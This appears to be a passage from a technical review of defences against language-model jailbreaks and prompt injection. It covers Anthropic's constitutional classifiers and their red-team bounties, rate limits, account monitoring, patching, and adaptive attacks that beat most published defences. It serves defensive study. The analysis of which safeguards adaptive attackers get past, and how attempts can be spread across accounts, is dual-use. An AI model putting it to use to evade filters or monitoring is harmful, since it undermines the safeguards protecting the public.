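Adding context made the detector worse on Llama, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring all the messages together worked best, but the score of 0.59 was still close to guessing. The best setting may therefore differ between models.

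When the detector scored several user messages together, it gave successful Crescendo attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. This fits the earlier evidence that the explicit content in Crescendo attacks appears in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't process. The study gives good reason to distrust detectors that process only the user's messages, but it doesn't test detectors that process both sides of the conversation.

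### Checking the answer before it reaches the user

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block harmful answers whether or not the attacker's prompt looks suspicious. A blocked answer also gives the attacker little information for improving the prompt. In the earlier example of a prompt that needs three improvements, hiding all partial progress raised the expected number of queries from 10 to 37.

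The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and then train the classifiers on the results. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

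*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak against an early version of its classifiers, offering up to $15,000. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model's, and nobody got more than six with similar detail.

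That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. But Anthropic measured its resistance with automated tests, so the thousands of hours of human effort tested the early version, not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

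*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, because some replies look harmless when read alone. The first exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two filters, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses less.

In the final version, that first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the representations the chat model has already computed. This makes it almost free to run. The developers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't stop a harmless reply. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

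final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic had people attack four versions of the system, using eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

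| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on so few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the first generation, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

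The improvement in the refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05%, or one in 2,000 queries, with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of queries. Refusals probably affect scientists most, since the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the full classifiers did.

No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final version, but outside experts could still find one. These classifiers also cover only a narrow group of weapons, so the results don't show how well similar filters would work for cybercrime, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart.

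### Limiting the number of attempts

An attacker who fails to get past a filter can keep trying, so a provider can also limit attempts or make them risky. A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may send in a given period. Anthropic's testers needed 198,000 queries to find one high-risk vulnerability in the final classifier system. An account limited to 1,000 queries a day would need more than six months to send that many.

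Rate limits are much less effective against attacks that need few queries. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, and a skilled person may need only a few messages. A limit low enough to stop these attacks would also stop ordinary users, and many business customers send thousands of legitimate queries a day. Providers can set separate limits for queries that a filter has flagged. These would affect fewer people.

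Account-level monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. A single refused request means little, but 40 slightly different versions of it suggest refinement. Even a weak detector becomes useful when its flags are counted for each account. Suppose it flags 10% of an attacker's attempts, independently of each other, and the provider reviews an account after three flags. The attacker has a 32% chance of triggering a review within 20 attempts and an 89% chance within 50. If the detector flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's queries, the chance of three flags in 50 queries is about one in 400,000.

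False alarms tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A toxicologist whose questions set off the detector 2% of the time would have about an 8% chance of a review after 50 queries. Novelists, security researchers and people who rephrase a wrongly refused question can also look like attackers. Providers can reduce the harm by having a person review an account before suspending it and by approving some professional users in advance.

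Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts, which leaves fewer warning signs on each. Providers can try to link such accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar prompts, but people who share an office or university network may look like one attacker. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and examine conversations, which reduces users' privacy. It does not work for models that people run on their own computers, and some attackers will switch to one, as criminals in the Cisco Talos logs did.

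Fast patching shortens how long a successful jailbreak is useful. A provider collects a few examples of a new attack, has a language model generate many variations, trains a filter on them and deploys it. The constitutional classifiers suit this approach because developers can revise the written rules or add a technique, then generate new training data, without retraining the chat model.

A patch can be too narrow or too broad. If it recognises only the wording of the original examples, an attacker can evade it with a small change. If it blocks the surrounding style, such as a kind of story or computer code, the model will also refuse harmless requests in that style. The provider should test the patch on attack variations kept out of training and on real, harmless conversations of the same form. Sheta and colleagues' results show how misleading artificial conversations can be for the second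 test.

Patching also depends on finding the attack. A reliable bypass causes few refusals, so bug bounties and filters that check the model's replies are more likely to find it than monitoring that counts refusals.

### What happens when testers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of old attacks, which is weak evidence that it will stop someone who studies it and changes tactics. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

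| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's real task in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful replies | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
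| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. These three defences target prompt injection, while RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks.

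Circuit Breakers, the RR defence from earlier sections, looks much stronger against some attacks than others. Its developers' single-prompt attacks rarely succeeded, but Gong and colleagues measured an average success rate of 17.0% across five multi-turn attacks, and Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. The studies used different requests and judges, so the exact differences mean little, but a developer who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated the defence.

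Nasr and colleagues made their tests deliberately hard. They gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and, for the separate detectors, let the attacker see the detector's confidence score, which a commercial product would normally hide. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort a typical attacker would need. They point out that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks, though determined attackers get past them.

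D-Judge, ProAct and the constitutional classifiers were not among the 12 defences. The classifiers have at least been tested by people paid to adapt their attacks to them. The low attack success rates against D-Judge and ProAct come mostly from attacks designed before those defences existed, and Nasr and colleagues found that kind of evidence unreliable.

### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

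If determined experts can eventually break almost any defence, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute recorded a fortyfold increase in this time for biological misuse. This is the clearest sign that safeguards can make such misuse much harder, although it compares only two models in one subject.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first-generation system, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The only one found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final version took 30 hours, but it wasn't universal, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

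These times also leave out everyone who failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final version, nearly 58 times the 30 hours spent by the person who found the vulnerability. The total is a better guide to what it would cost to hire people until one of them succeeded, but with only one discovery, even that estimate is very rough.

Expert time also depends on the testers' experience and tools. Someone who has broken an earlier version may need only a fraction of the time, and better automated tools can reduce the hours even if the defence hasn't changed. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator would need testers of similar skill, the same tools and questions, and a record of the hours spent on failed attempts. Evaluators should also report whether the provider suspended accounts or patched weaknesses during the test, because a real attacker would have to work around both.
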